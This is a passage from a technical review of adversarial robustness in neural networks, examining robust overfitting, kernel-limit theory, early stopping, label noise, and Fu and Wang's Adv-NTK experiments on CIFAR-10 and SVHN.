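Good accuracy on unperturbed inputs does not protect against this. Some kernel methods fit every noisy label and still predict well on average, because the fitted function is smooth except for narrow spikes at the training inputs. Hou and colleagues prove that one such method has infinite adversarial risk after a finite training time. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) similarly concludes that linear models and a linearised network cannot be robust if they fit noisy data exactly and still generalise well, even when the true function is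 robust. Hou and colleagues object that the paper's assumptions about the true function effectively reduce the NTK to a linear model.

Fu and Wang prove that prolonged adversarial training converges to the standard solution, although Hou and colleagues also cite them as having shown that it eventually degrades robustness. That conclusion needs a further premise, which the later theorems supply only for noisy labels in a fixed dimension. These theorems don't transfer directly to photographs with 3,072 pixel values and mostly correct labels.

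### Why the attack leaves no trace

In linear models, the attack has a lasting effect even under squared loss. As described earlier, adversarial training against small ℓ∞ attacks leads to the interpolator with the smallest ℓ1 norm, while standard training from zero weights leads to the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm. A model with two weights shows which of Fu and Wang's simplifications removes this effect.

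Suppose a linear model has a single training input x = (2, 1) with target 1, and its weights w start close to zero. Standard training moves w along x and ends near (0.4, 0.2). Adversarial training with any ℓ∞ budget below 2 ends at (0.5, 0), which fits the target equally well. The ℓ1 norm of w is then 0.5 instead of 0.6, so an attack of a given size moves the output by a sixth less.

The difference comes from a single term in the gradient. If e is the error at the perturbed input x + δ, the gradient of ½e² with respect to w is

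e · (x + δ) = e · x + e · δ

For an ℓ∞ attack, δ equals ε · sign(e) · sign(w), so the second term is ε|e| · sign(w), which shrinks both weights by the same amount at each training step. The first term then repairs the fit by moving w along (2, 1), which restores the first weight more than the second. Over many steps, this moves weight from the second coordinate to the first.

Fu and Wang's linearised model takes the parameter gradient at the original input, so only e · x remains. The weights can then move only along x and must end near (0.4, 0.2). By changing e, the attack can alter only how fast they get there.

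Freezing the slopes removes the same incentive from the attack's side, because a flatter function then suffers no less damage.

A further difference is that the attack in the theory is proportional to the error and so disappears when the network fits its labels, whereas PGD with a fixed budget goes on attacking. This looks like the obvious reason for the fading, but changing it alone would not alter the end point. Suppose the linearised model faced a fixed ℓ2 budget ε, with its slopes still frozen and its parameter gradients still taken at the original inputs. Each perturbed error would have size |r_i| + ε√κ_i, and the same calculation would give

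dV/dt = −2 Σ_i (r_i² + ε√κ_i |r_i|)

V now falls even faster, and the errors reach zero in finite time instead of only approaching it. With one example, a kernel value of 1, an initial error of 1, κ = 2 and ε = 0.5, this takes about 0.88 units of time. The model still ends at the standard solution.

A fixed budget has a lasting effect only if the slopes are also the function's actual slopes. The attack then raises the loss even after a perfect fit, by an amount that depends on how steep the function is, so training can still lower the loss by moving to a flatter interpolator. If the attack instead vanishes as the error goes to zero, it does not favour one interpolator over another.

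Zhang and Li kept both features in a kernel model with squared loss and found that, when the explicit penalty is too small, the function instead ends up flat at the training inputs and steep between them. They attribute the loss of robustness to the attack's effect persisting and distorting the function, which is nearly the opposite of Fu and Wang's kernel theory, where robustness is lost because that effect disappears.

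The closed formula and the argument for degeneration both require squared loss, but most image classifiers train on cross-entropy. With logistic loss, the argument's starting point does not hold, because the errors on separable data never reach zero and the bias towards the robust max-margin direction remains.

### A slope that training cannot change

The frozen slopes follow from letting the number of input coordinates n_0 go to infinity while the perturbation keeps a bounded ℓ2 length (see the previous section). But this limit also has a consequence that Fu and Wang do not discuss and that undermines the explanation.

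The slope √κ at each training input stays the same up to any fixed time T, so an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can shift the output there by about ε√κ at any point in that period. The same is true at a new input, since a bounded perturbation hardly changes its kernel values with the training set. Adversarial training therefore cannot flatten such a network or later make it steeper again.

In this limit, robust accuracy can change only if the unperturbed outputs move closer to or further from the decision boundary. Training cannot affect the attack in any other way, so the adversarial loss on the training set is lowest when the network fits every unperturbed label. Adversarial training then ends at the standard solution because no network it can reach has a lower adversarial loss. Training never made the network more resistant by making it flatter, so the final network has not lost any such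 resistance.

All the sensitivity to attack in this limit comes from the random initial weights. Fu and Wang cite a related 2022 proof by Yunjuan Wang and colleagues that two-layer networks are vulnerable to attack when they stay close to their initial weights. That proof assumes inputs lie on the unit sphere, an assumption Fu and Wang consider unrealistic.

Averaging the network over random initialisations removes the initial function and with it the remaining sensitivity. In the strict limit in n_0, the averaged network would therefore be robust to every perturbation of bounded length. Fu and Wang tested such an averaged network, with infinitely wide hidden layers, on CIFAR-10 and found robust accuracies as low as 1.3%, so the limit does not describe these images. A higher resolution would not help, because the ℓ2 length of an ℓ∞ perturbation grows as fast as that of the image.

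Hou and colleagues contrast the degeneration result with a 2019 proof by Gao and colleagues that adversarial training, given a suitable training time, can reach the best robust parameters in a small neighbourhood of the initial ones. The two results need not conflict. If the kernel can distinguish a perturbed input from the original, the best robust parameters nearby may differ from the standard solution. In Fu and Wang's limit, the kernel cannot distinguish the two inputs, and every perfect fit is equally good.

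### Infinite time and finite width

The degeneration result describes the linearised network as t goes to infinity, but Theorem 2 guarantees that a real network stays close to it only up to a fixed time T. One can still combine the two results by choosing T large enough for the linearised network to come within any desired distance of the standard solution, and then choosing a width at which the real network follows it closely until T. This proves that a sufficiently wide network comes close to the standard solution at some point in its training, but not that it stays there.

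The required time T may be very long. Without an attack, the error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ takes 4.6/λ units of time to fall to 1% of its initial value. For the 512 handwritten digits that Jacot and colleagues analysed, this is about 100 units for the leading pattern and 5,900 for the third, and the other 509 patterns take at least as long as the third. An attack shortens these times, but the bound in the proof of Theorem 2 grows so fast with T that the proof may cover only enormously wide networks.

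### Does the last checkpoint resemble a standard network?

If reversion to the standard solution causes robust overfitting, a network at the end of a long adversarial training run should be about as fragile as one trained without attacks. Fu and Wang's results allow a similar comparison, though they did not present it as a test. They trained finite networks adversarially on 12,000 images with squared loss, and computed the standard solution of an infinitely wide network from the same number of images. The finite networks had 512 neurons per layer, or 256 channels if convolutional, and trained for 20,000 updates, about 213 passes through the data.

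The table gives robust test accuracy under ten steps of PGD, averaged over three runs, for two ℓ∞ budgets. "Adversarial" is the finite network at the end of training, and "standard" is the infinitely wide network trained without attacks.

| Dataset and network | Adversarial, 4/255 (%) | Standard, 4/255 (%) | Adversarial, 8/255 (%) | Standard, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 3 fully connected layers | 30.6 | 9.9 | 26.9 | 2.8 |
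| CIFAR-10, 5 fully connected layers | 28.7 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 convolutional layers | 18.3 | 5.0 | 12.6 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 28.0 | 17.1 | 15.1 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 26.6 | 25.4 | 16.1 | 9.6 |
| SVHN, 3 convolutional layers | 57.1 | 7.2 | 34.9 | 2.9 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 48.1 | 24.2 | 30.4 | 10.1 |

In almost every case, the adversarially trained finite network is still far more robust at the end of training than the infinitely wide one. The exception is the ResNet-34 at the smaller budget, where the two are close. The comparison is weakest for the ResNets, because the finite ones average their features over the whole image before the last layer and the infinitely wide ones do not.

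The table leaves out networks that failed to train. Several of the deeper CIFAR-10 networks scored exactly 10.00% in all three runs, and all the fully connected networks on SVHN scored 19.59%. A network that gives every picture the same label would produce these scores, so counting them as complete degeneration would be wrong. Some others, such as the three-layer convolutional network at the larger budget on CIFAR-10, did only slightly better than chance.

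This test is also not perfectly controlled, because the two models differ in width as well as in training. A finite network of the same design with standard training would be a better control, but Fu and Wang do not report one. It would probably not change the result for the larger budget, because ordinary networks with standard training have almost no robust accuracy at that budget.

The larger networks that Rice and colleagues trained are no closer to degeneration. Their CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet still withstood attacks on almost half of the test pictures at its last checkpoint. A network that was turning into its standard counterpart should also gain clean accuracy. Wide ResNets reach a clean error of about 4% on CIFAR-10 with standard training, but in this run clean error fell by only half a point after robust accuracy peaked, about a twentieth of the way to that level. Over the same period,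 the network lost about a seventh of its robust accuracy. On SVHN, clean error fell by only 0.2 points under either budget.

In other runs, clean error rose. On CIFAR-100 with ℓ2 attacks, it went from 37.5% to 39.9%. The ℓ2 run on ImageNet came closest to losing all its robustness, with robust accuracy averaging 5.2% over the last five epochs, but its clean error rose from 40.1% to 63.2%. The ImageNet figures are noisy, as noted earlier, but a network whose clean error rises this much is not approaching the result of successful standard training.

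The theory concerns infinite training time, and these runs may have been too short. When Wang and colleagues doubled a CIFAR-10 run from 400 to 800 epochs, the network lost little more robustness. However, their schedule lowered the learning rate as the run progressed, so the later epochs added less effective training time than the same number of earlier ones. Rice and colleagues and Fu and Wang also used weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero. The theory doesn't include weight decay, and a network trained with it need not settle on a perfect fit.

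The drop in robust accuracy that Rice and colleagues observed on CIFAR-10 occurred within about 100 epochs of the peak, when the network was still very different from a standard one. If degeneration occurs only long after such a run ends, as the reply implies, the claim about the limit can still hold, but something else must explain the drop.

In one of Fu and Wang's own experiments, the robust accuracy of a network with five convolutional layers, trained on SVHN at the smaller budget, rose throughout training. They suggest that 20,000 updates were too few for the decay to appear, so the short run acted like early stopping. But the run lasted slightly longer than the 200 epochs after which Rice and colleagues usually stopped. The theory does not predict when the decay should begin, so it is consistent with either outcome.

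### Robust accuracy on the training pictures

The training set allows a clearer test, one that doesn't depend on how long training would have to last. If robust test accuracy falls because the network is reverting to the standard solution, attacks should also start to succeed on the training pictures. Ordinary networks given standard training classify those pictures almost perfectly when unperturbed, but misclassify nearly all of them under an attack of the usual strength.

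Rice and colleagues report that training beyond the peak continues to reduce robust training loss substantially, while robust test loss rises. The small networks that Tsilivis and colleagues trained with gradient descent are an extreme case, since they overfitted in this way despite reaching 100% robust training accuracy.

This is strong evidence against reversion in finite networks but weaker evidence against the kernel formula. A kernel model that fits every label gives exactly the right output on each training image, so an attack has to change the output more there than on a typical test image. The model might therefore be fairly robust on its training set but fragile elsewhere. Fu and Wang report only robust test accuracy for their infinitely wide networks, so their figures do not show whether this happens.

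In the strict limit, the theory agrees with the observed direction of change. Since the slopes stay constant while the training errors shrink, robust training accuracy should eventually rise. Robust test accuracy could still fall if fitting the last, slowest error patterns made the unperturbed outputs on new pictures worse. That fall would come from fitting those patterns, which standard training also does, rather than from losing something that only adversarial training had provided.

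## Why is a kernel model more robust when its training is stopped early?

A kernel model first fits the error patterns with large eigenvalues, and it can usually do so with an output that changes gradually between nearby inputs. It fits the patterns with small eigenvalues later, and these can require much steeper changes, so stopping early leaves most of the steepness out. This applies to standard training as much as to adversarial training, so robust accuracy could peak and then decline even if no regularising effect were fading. However, the protection depends on whether the patterns the model learns first happen to be robust to the attack, and some wide networks are vulnerable at every stage of training.

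### What the late patterns cost

Suppose the model starts with an output of zero and trains on squared loss. Let v_i be the eigenvectors of Θ, each of length one, with eigenvalues λ_i, and let c_i = v_i·y be the part of the labels that lies along v_i. The filter formula then becomes a sum over patterns:

f_t(x) = Σ_i (1 − e^(−λ_i t)) · (c_i/λ_i) · Θ(x,X) v_i

The norm ‖f‖ that kernel ridge regression penalises limits how sensitive this function can be. A perturbation changes the output by at most ‖f‖ times the distance it moves the input in the kernel's feature space. Pattern i contributes

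(1 − e^(−λ_i t)) · |c_i| / √λ_i

to the norm, and the squares of these contributions add up to ‖f‖². The division by √λ_i makes patterns with small eigenvalues expensive. For the handwritten digits that Jacot and colleagues analysed, a complete fit of the third pattern adds 7.7 times as much as a complete fit of the first, if the labels have equal parts along both. At time 100, when the model has fitted 99% of the first pattern and 7.5% of the third, the third contributes only 0.6 times as much as the first.

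The factor (1 − e^(−λt))/√λ is never more than about 0.64√t, however small λ is. Stopping at time t therefore keeps the norm below about 0.64√t times the length of the label vector. Without stopping, the norm can grow to the length of the label vector divided by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue.

The norm sets only an upper limit on sensitivity, and a function with a large norm need not be steep near the data. Shrinking all of a classifier's scores by the same factor also doesn't make it more robust, because the scores' distance from the decision threshold shrinks as much as the slope. Early stopping can therefore make a classifier more robust only by changing how much each pattern contributes relative to the others.

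### Robust and non-robust features

Tsilivis and Kempe tested how robust the individual patterns are. They took the model at the end of training and treated each term of the sum as a classifier of its own, which they call a feature:

f^(i)(x) = (c_i/λ_i) · Θ(x,X) v_i

A feature's usefulness is its accuracy on held-out pictures, and its robustness is its accuracy after an FGSM attack on that feature alone. One task was to recognise the ten handwritten digits of MNIST, with an attack budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The other was to tell cars from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. The kernels came from infinitely wide networks, fully connected or convolutional, with one to five layers.

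Among the 100 features with the largest eigenvalues, the robust ones were mostly at the very top of the spectrum. Many others were useful but not robust, meaning they predicted the class well but lost nearly all their accuracy under attack. The top features often had a recognisable meaning. For cars and aeroplanes, the fourth seemed to respond to the dominant colour and the fifth to horizontal edges, while the non-robust ones looked like noise. The pattern was similar across architectures.

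This supports the account of early stopping, since the features at the top of the spectrum are also the ones the model learns first. But attacking features one at a time is not a good test of how they behave in combination. Tsilivis and Kempe built new models from only the most robust features. On cars and aeroplanes they obtained some robustness, and an intermediate number of features gave the best result. On the ten digits, they found no selection that combined reasonable accuracy with robustness. Their method differs from early stopping because it ranks features by measured robustness and keeps the chosen ones at full strength. Still, their results suggest that the features of a standard kernel may not be enough for a robust classifier, however one chooses among them.

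### Attacks computed from the kernel

The kernel formula also predicts where a trained network is vulnerable. For labels of +1 and −1, the one-step ℓ∞ attack on the kernel model is

x − ε · y · sign(∇x f_t(x))

Computing the attack requires the architecture, the training data and the training time, but not the weights of any trained network. Tsilivis and Kempe used such attacks on real networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 or 10,000 neurons. They trained the networks without attacks for 100,000 passes through the data, using squared loss and a small learning rate, so the networks stayed close to the kernel regime.

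The kernel's gradients pointed in nearly the same direction as the network's throughout training. On cars and aeroplanes, the kernel attack lowered the network's accuracy about as much as an attack that used the network's weights, and both eventually brought it to 0%. The results on digits were similar. To make the comparison, Tsilivis and Kempe subtracted the untrained network's output and matched the two time scales by hand at one point. With these adjustments, the kernel model accounts well for the fragility of these networks.

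### When a good stopping time exists

The top of the spectrum is more robust than the rest in these experiments, but no general law guarantees it. Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, worked out for linear models when early stopping finds a robust solution and when it cannot. In their model, the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, and the targets follow a linear rule w₀·x. The amount of training data is unlimited, so label noise has no effect. Training is standard, and the attack comes only at test time. Starting from zero weights, gradient flow gives

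w(t) = (I − e^(−tΣ)) w₀

This is the same filter with the covariance in place of the kernel matrix, so the model learns the input directions with large variance first. Under an attack of size r, its average squared error is

‖w − w₀‖_Σ² + r²‖w‖*² + 2√(2/π) · r · ‖w − w₀‖_Σ · ‖w‖*

The term ‖w − w₀‖_Σ² is the error without an attack, and ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights.

Suppose there are two uncorrelated inputs with variances 1 and 0.01, the true weights w₀ are (1, 3), and the attack is ℓ2 with r = 0.5. The second input accounts for 8% of the variance in the targets, but its weight makes up 90% of the squared length of w₀, which the attacker exploits.

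| Training time | Weights | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 1.75 | (0.83, 0.05) | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Infinite | (1, 3) | 0 | 2.50 |

Full training recovers the true rule but performs worst of the three under attack. Stopping near time 1.75 gives the most robust model on the training path. With an attack budget below about 0.08, no linear model would do better than the true weights, so stopping early would not help.

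Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that, for ℓ2 attacks of any size, stopping training at the best moment gives a model whose error under attack is at most 1.69 times the lowest that any linear model can achieve. If the inputs have equal variance in every direction, the model achieves that lowest error exactly. The proof uses an earlier result that the most robust linear model under ℓ2 attacks is a ridge solution, which early stopping approximates.

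Early stopping can fail badly against other attacks. Suppose there are 10,001 uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, with a true weight of 1 on one of them and 0.001 on each of the rest. The small weights explain only about 1% of the variance in the targets, but with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 they together let the attacker shift the output by 1, compared with 0.1 for the large weight. Setting the small weights to zero gives an error under attack of 0.036. Gradient flow can't remove only the small weights, because when the inputs have equal variances it moves all the weights towards their final values in the same proportion. The lowest error under attack on its path is 0.97, about 27 times as high.

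Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that this ratio can grow without limit for ℓ∞ attacks as the number of inputs grows. They also prove that it can be arbitrarily large with only two inputs for Mahalanobis attacks, in which the attacker can move the input further in some directions than in others.

They also give a condition under which stopping suffices for a general attack norm. It applies to gradient flow on data rescaled to have equal variance in every direction, which shrinks w₀ uniformly. Let g be a subgradient of the dual norm at w₀, which for ℓ∞ attacks is the vector of signs of the true weights. If

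‖g‖ · ‖w₀‖* ≥ c · ‖g‖_(Σ⁻¹) · ‖w₀‖_Σ

for some positive c, where ‖g‖ uses the attacker's norm, then the best stopping time comes within a factor of 1.11 · max(1, 1/c²) of the optimum. For ℓ∞ attacks and d uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, the condition becomes ‖w₀‖₁ ≥ c√d · ‖w₀‖₂. It holds with c close to 1 if all the true weights have similar sizes. In the example with 10,001 inputs, c is only 0.11, so the guarantee allows a factor of about 93.

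If the inputs are uncorrelated, rescaling them to suit the attack makes early stopping nearly optimal for any ℓp norm, but the right scaling depends on the unknown w₀. Scetbon and Dohmatob therefore propose estimating w₀ and Σ first and then minimising a simpler approximation to the error under attack. For ℓ∞ attacks on uncorrelated inputs, this method sets small weights to zero and shrinks the others, much as the lasso does.

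In a kernel model, the architecture and the training inputs fix the order of learning, and that order is not adapted to an ℓ∞ attack. Adversarial training does not necessarily help in the kernel limit either. As shown earlier, when an infinitely wide ReLU network has equal attack speeds, adversarial training only makes it follow the standard path faster.

### Overfitting without label noise

With unlimited data, the final model is at least the true rule, but with limited data it usually isn't, even if every label is correct. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) analyses the limited-data case for n examples with d independent Gaussian coordinates each, where n and d are both large and d/n is fixed. The targets are exactly θ*·x, where θ* has length one. The attacker may move an input by up to ε, but only at right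 angles to θ*, so an attack never changes the correct answer.

The error of a fitted model has two parts here. The parallel error P is the amount by which the model falls short along θ*, and the orthogonal error O is the length of its weights in all other directions. The average squared error under attack is

P² + (1 + ε²)O² + √( (8ε²/π) · O² · (P² + O²) )

Without an attack, this is P² + O². An attack gives the orthogonal error more weight, and ridge regression reduces that error but increases the parallel one.

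With two coordinates per training example and ε = 0.4, the formulas give a modest reduction in error under attack, from 0.766 for the minimum-norm interpolator to 0.746 for the best ridge penalty. The penalty slightly raises the error without an attack, from 0.50 to 0.52. With eight coordinates per example, the interpolator's error under attack is 1.09, worse than the 1.00 of a model that always predicts zero. Part of the benefit of regularisation in this setting therefore comes from shrinking all predictions, which wouldn't help a classifier.

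Donhauser and colleagues also studied classification, where rescaling all the weights doesn't change the predicted label. They trained logistic regression adversarially against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 0.1, on 1,000 examples with 8,000 coordinates, of which only one determined the label. Weakening the ridge penalty continued to raise the robust test error long after the model classified every perturbed training example correctly. Running gradient descent for too long had the same effect. At this budget, an ordinary attack pushes about 8% of the training examples across the true boundary, which amounts to label noise, but the model still overfitted when trained without such perturbations.

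Their theorem gives the limiting robust error with and without a ridge penalty, for perturbation budgets that shrink as 1/√d. Values calculated from it confirm that the penalty lowers robust error. They studied early stopping in classification only through simulations. They also found that small neural networks trained on a cleaned set of the digits 1 and 3 were more robust when stopped early than at convergence.

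Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that the ridge penalty helps by concentrating the weights on fewer coordinates. With a strong penalty, the solution mainly has a large average margin under attack, which a model can get from the one coordinate that matters. With a weak penalty, the solution has a large minimum margin. To raise the margin of its worst training example, the model has to put weight on many other coordinates, which increases the ℓ1 norm that an ℓ∞ attacker exploits. In their simulations, the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm rose with the robust test error.

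This example also counts against fading regularisation as a general explanation. Long training here leads to the robust max-margin direction, where the regularisation from the attack never disappears, yet robust accuracy still falls.

### Overfitting with label noise

Noisy labels make the case for stopping early much stronger, at least in low dimensions. Hou and colleagues proved that kernel-regime networks become fragile when they fit such labels. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, extend this negative result to every method that fits the training labels closely. Their result assumes that the inputs lie in a cube of fixed dimension with a density bounded above and away from zero, that the true function is smooth, and that the noise is Gaussian.

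Consider all methods whose error on each training label is at most δ. For attacks of radius r, the worst-case risk of the best of them is, up to constant factors, the lowest risk achievable without the restriction plus an extra term. This term is the average, over test inputs x, of the expected value of

max over training inputs x_i within r of x of ( |ξ_i| − δ )₊²

Here ξ_i is the noise in label i, and the subscript + replaces negative values of |ξ_i| − δ with zero. As in the result of Hou and colleagues, the attacker exploits the noisiest label within reach. If δ is zero and k training inputs are within reach, the largest squared noise is roughly 2σ² ln k for large k, where σ² is the noise variance. More data raises k, which makes an interpolating model less robust. Peng and Yang call this effect the curse of sample size.

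A model whose training stops early has larger errors on noisy labels, so it can avoid the extra term, although the theorem doesn't show that it will be robust. The curse of sample size is consistent with the experiments in which millions of generated images prevented robust overfitting, because those networks did not come close to fitting their training sets.

### Networks that are fragile throughout training

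Stopping early helps only if training passes through a robust function, and some networks that stay near their random starting point never reach one. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) study ReLU networks with one hidden layer of m neurons, fixed output weights of ±1/√m, and inputs of length one. If no neuron's weight vector moves further than C/√m from its starting value, for some constant C, then with high probability a single gradient step on the input changes the predicted class. The length of this step is of order 1/√d, where d is the number of input coordinates. For slightly larger perturbations, the robust error is at least 90%.

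A randomly initialised network of this kind has outputs of order 1, but their slope with respect to the input is of order √d. Small changes to the weights do not affect either enough to matter, so changing the input by order 1/√d can still flip the output's sign. This holds simultaneously for all weights close enough to initialisation. It therefore applies to any training method that keeps the weights there, including adversarial training, regardless of when training stops.

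However, the theorem applies only to widths between d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), up to constants. For d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, the lower limit is about 9 million and the upper limit is about 140, so no width qualifies unless the constants are very favourable. If both constants were 1, some widths would qualify only for inputs with more than about 3 million coordinates.

The experiments suggest that the conclusion holds more widely. Wang and colleagues used PGD to train networks to distinguish the digits 0 and 1, moving the weights back whenever they got too far from their starting values. With 1,000 neurons, robust accuracy fell sharply to zero at an attack budget of about 5/√d, or 0.18 for full-size images scaled to length one. At a fixed budget of 0.2, robust accuracy rose from zero to nearly 100% once the weights could move further than about 25/√m. These networks could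 become robust, but only if their weights moved further than the lazy regime allows.

The fragility in this proof comes from the steep random function at initialisation, and some designs remove that function. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) duplicate every neuron and give the copy the opposite sign, so the output and its slope start at zero. They study models that fit the training labels exactly after standard training. The inputs lie on a sphere of radius √d. They measure sensitivity as the length of the input times the slope at a random test point, and count a model as robust if this sensitivity stays bounded as the problem grows.

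They compare two kinds of linearised network with one hidden layer:

- In a random-feature model, the hidden weights stay random and only the output weights learn. With noisy labels and common activation functions such as tanh, its sensitivity grows at least as fast as N^(1/6), where N is the number of training examples, however many neurons it has. The proof requires N to grow more slowly than d^(3/2).
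- In an NTK model, the hidden weights learn. If the activation function is even, meaning that φ(−z) = φ(z), the sensitivity stays bounded once the number of parameters sufficiently exceeds d × N, even if the labels are noisy.

Sensitivity grows slowly in the random-feature model, since N^(1/6) is only about 6 for 50,000 examples. In the experiments, an NTK model with a quadratic activation function became less sensitive as it grew, while one with tanh levelled off at a sensitivity about ten times as high. The guarantee requires an even activation function, which tanh and ReLU are not, so it doesn't cover the most common networks.

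The NTK result shows that a model can fit noise exactly without being fragile. This is consistent with the theorem of Peng and Yang because the training inputs are so sparse in a high-dimensional space that a smooth function can pass through all the noisy labels. But the proof limits the number of neurons to a constant multiple of the input dimension d, so robustness requires, up to constants, fewer training examples than input coordinates. CIFAR-10 has about 16 times as many training images (50,000) as coordinates per image (3,072).

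## How well does an infinitely wide network reproduce the robustness of a finite one?

On CIFAR-10, an infinitely wide network can roughly match the robustness of small finite networks at the end of adversarial training, but not their peak robustness. The evidence comes from Adv-NTK, which Fu and Wang present as the first adversarial training algorithm for infinitely wide networks. Many of the finite networks in their experiments barely trained, so the match is less impressive than it looks from the scores.

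### How Adv-NTK works

In the kernel formula, an attack affects the network's outputs only through Ξ(t), the diagonal matrix of effective training times. Adv-NTK does not simulate adversarial training to find these times. It treats them as free parameters, written ϖ, and looks for the values that make the network most robust on held-out images. Averaged over random starting points, the network is

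f(x) = Θ(x,X) Θ⁻¹ (I − e^(−Θ·Diag(ϖ))) y

Fu and Wang took 12,000 training images, used 10,000 for X and y, and fitted ϖ on the other 2,000 as follows.

1. Start with every entry of ϖ at zero, so the network outputs zero for every image.
2. Draw 128 held-out images and perturb them with ten steps of PGD against the current network.
3. Compute the gradient of the squared loss on the perturbed images with respect to ϖ, and rescale it to length one.
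4. Move ϖ a fixed distance against this gradient (0.1 on CIFAR-10, 1 on SVHN), and return to the second step until there have been 50 updates.

Adv-NTK never attacks the 10,000 images that define the network, whereas in the theory Ξ(t) results from attacks on the training images. In the infinite-width limit, all ten class scores of an image share one effective training time, but Adv-NTK fits a separate time for each image and class, 100,000 in all, and does not constrain these times to be positive.

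The method scales poorly with the amount of data. Using all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images instead of 10,000 would make the kernel matrix 25 times as large, and inverting it would take about 125 times as much computation.

### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Fu and Wang compared Adv-NTK with the finite networks trained adversarially on all 12,000 images and with the plain NTK, the standard solution of an infinitely wide network for the same images. The table gives robust test accuracy under ten steps of PGD, averaged over three runs.

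| Network | Finite, 4/255 (%) | Plain NTK, 4/255 (%) | Adv-NTK, 4/255 (%) | Finite, 8/255 (%) | Plain NTK, 8/255 (%) | Adv-NTK, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fully connected layers | 30.64 | 9.93 | 27.35 | 26.93 | 2.81 | 23.45 |
| 5 fully connected layers | 28.70 | 16.24 | 29.04 | 21.05 | 4.74 | 21.90 |
| 10 fully connected layers | 10.00 | 24.43 | 30.91 | 10.00 | 10.04 | 20.21 |
| 3 convolutional layers | 18.29 | 5.01 | 29.31 | 12.62 | 1.31 | 26.79 |
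| 5 convolutional layers | 20.10 | 7.99 | 30.46 | 11.12 | 1.65 | 23.48 |
| 10 convolutional layers | 10.00 | 16.02 | 26.61 | 10.00 | 3.50 | 13.13 |
| ResNet-18 | 28.01 | 17.09 | 28.43 | 15.11 | 4.07 | 21.46 |
| ResNet-34 | 26.61 | 25.42 | 29.19 | 16.11 | 9.64 | 21.00 |

Adv-NTK is more robust than the plain NTK in every row, even though its kernel uses 2,000 fewer images. The improvement shrinks as the networks get deeper. For fully connected networks at the smaller budget, it falls from 17.4 points with three layers to 6.5 with ten, mainly because the plain NTK becomes more robust.

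The comparison with finite networks is harder to read. Fu and Wang also tested depths of four and eight layers, which makes 20 comparisons apart from the ResNets. Adv-NTK comes out ahead in 16 of them, but most of these wins mean little:

- In seven, the finite network failed to train and scored exactly 10.00% in all three runs.
- The finite network with eight convolutional layers averaged 12.68% at 4/255, with a standard deviation of 4.64. Two failed runs and a third at about 18% would produce exactly these figures.
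- With three to five convolutional layers at 8/255, the finite networks scored between 10.4% and 12.6%, hardly better than chance.

Of Adv-NTK's five remaining wins, two are for five fully connected layers, where it leads by less than a point. The other three are for three to five convolutional layers at 4/255, where it leads by 10 to 12 points. These finite convolutional networks may also have trained badly, since they score well below the fully connected ones even though convolution normally helps with photographs. Their learning rate started at 0.1, while Fu and Wang started at 0.01 for the ResNets and on SVHN.

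The finite networks with three or four fully connected layers did train properly, and they beat Adv-NTK by 2 to 3.5 points at both budgets. For this kind of network, the infinitely wide version comes close to the final robustness of the finite one. Fu and Wang do not report accuracy on unperturbed images, so we do not know how much of it, if any, was lost in gaining this robustness.

### SVHN reverses the result

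On SVHN, the finite convolutional networks are far more robust at the smaller budget. With four layers, the finite network scores 58.50%, Adv-NTK 31.74% and the plain NTK 9.74%. The finite network's lead over Adv-NTK is 34 points with three layers and 22 with five. A finite ResNet-18 is also more robust, scoring 48.10% against 32.70% at 4/255 and 30.36% against 13.96% at 8/255.

For the ResNets, Fu and Wang attribute the gap to pooling, the averaging over the whole image that only the finite versions use. Computing the exact kernel of an infinitely wide network with pooling takes too much time and memory. Random sampling makes the kernel practical to compute for standard training, but nobody had adapted it to attacks, so they left pooling out. Pooling can't explain the gap for the simpler convolutional networks, because neither the finite nor the infinite versions use it. For those networks,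 they suggest that the finite versions gain extra robustness from behaving nonlinearly during adversarial training.

Apart from the ResNets, the only finite SVHN network that clearly learned to resist attacks was the one with three convolutional layers at 8/255, which scored 34.92% against Adv-NTK's 20.20%. The rest failed or nearly failed. The failed networks scored 19.59% at 8/255, and Adv-NTK scored even lower when it had eight or ten layers, whether fully connected or convolutional. Its deepest convolutional version scored 7.08%.

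These experiments give little support to Ribeiro and colleagues' proposal to use adversarial training of infinitely wide networks to choose architectures and hyperparameters. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, Adv-NTK improves steadily as fully connected networks get deeper, while the finite networks get worse and eventually fail. On SVHN at the same budget, Adv-NTK scores highest (36.38%) with a fully connected network whose finite counterpart did not train at all.

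### The peak that Adv-NTK does not reach

The finite-network scores above come from the end of training. Fu and Wang also recorded robust test accuracy during training, for five-layer networks and ResNets. In most of the CIFAR-10 runs, this accuracy rose quickly and then declined slowly, the usual pattern of robust overfitting. Adv-NTK matched or beat many of the final networks, but Fu and Wang acknowledge that it could not beat the best network obtained during training.

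Comparing Adv-NTK with the finite network's best checkpoint is fairer than comparing it with the last one. Adv-NTK uses 2,000 held-out images to choose its parameters, and early stopping also uses held-out images to choose the best checkpoint, but the last checkpoint is used without any such selection.

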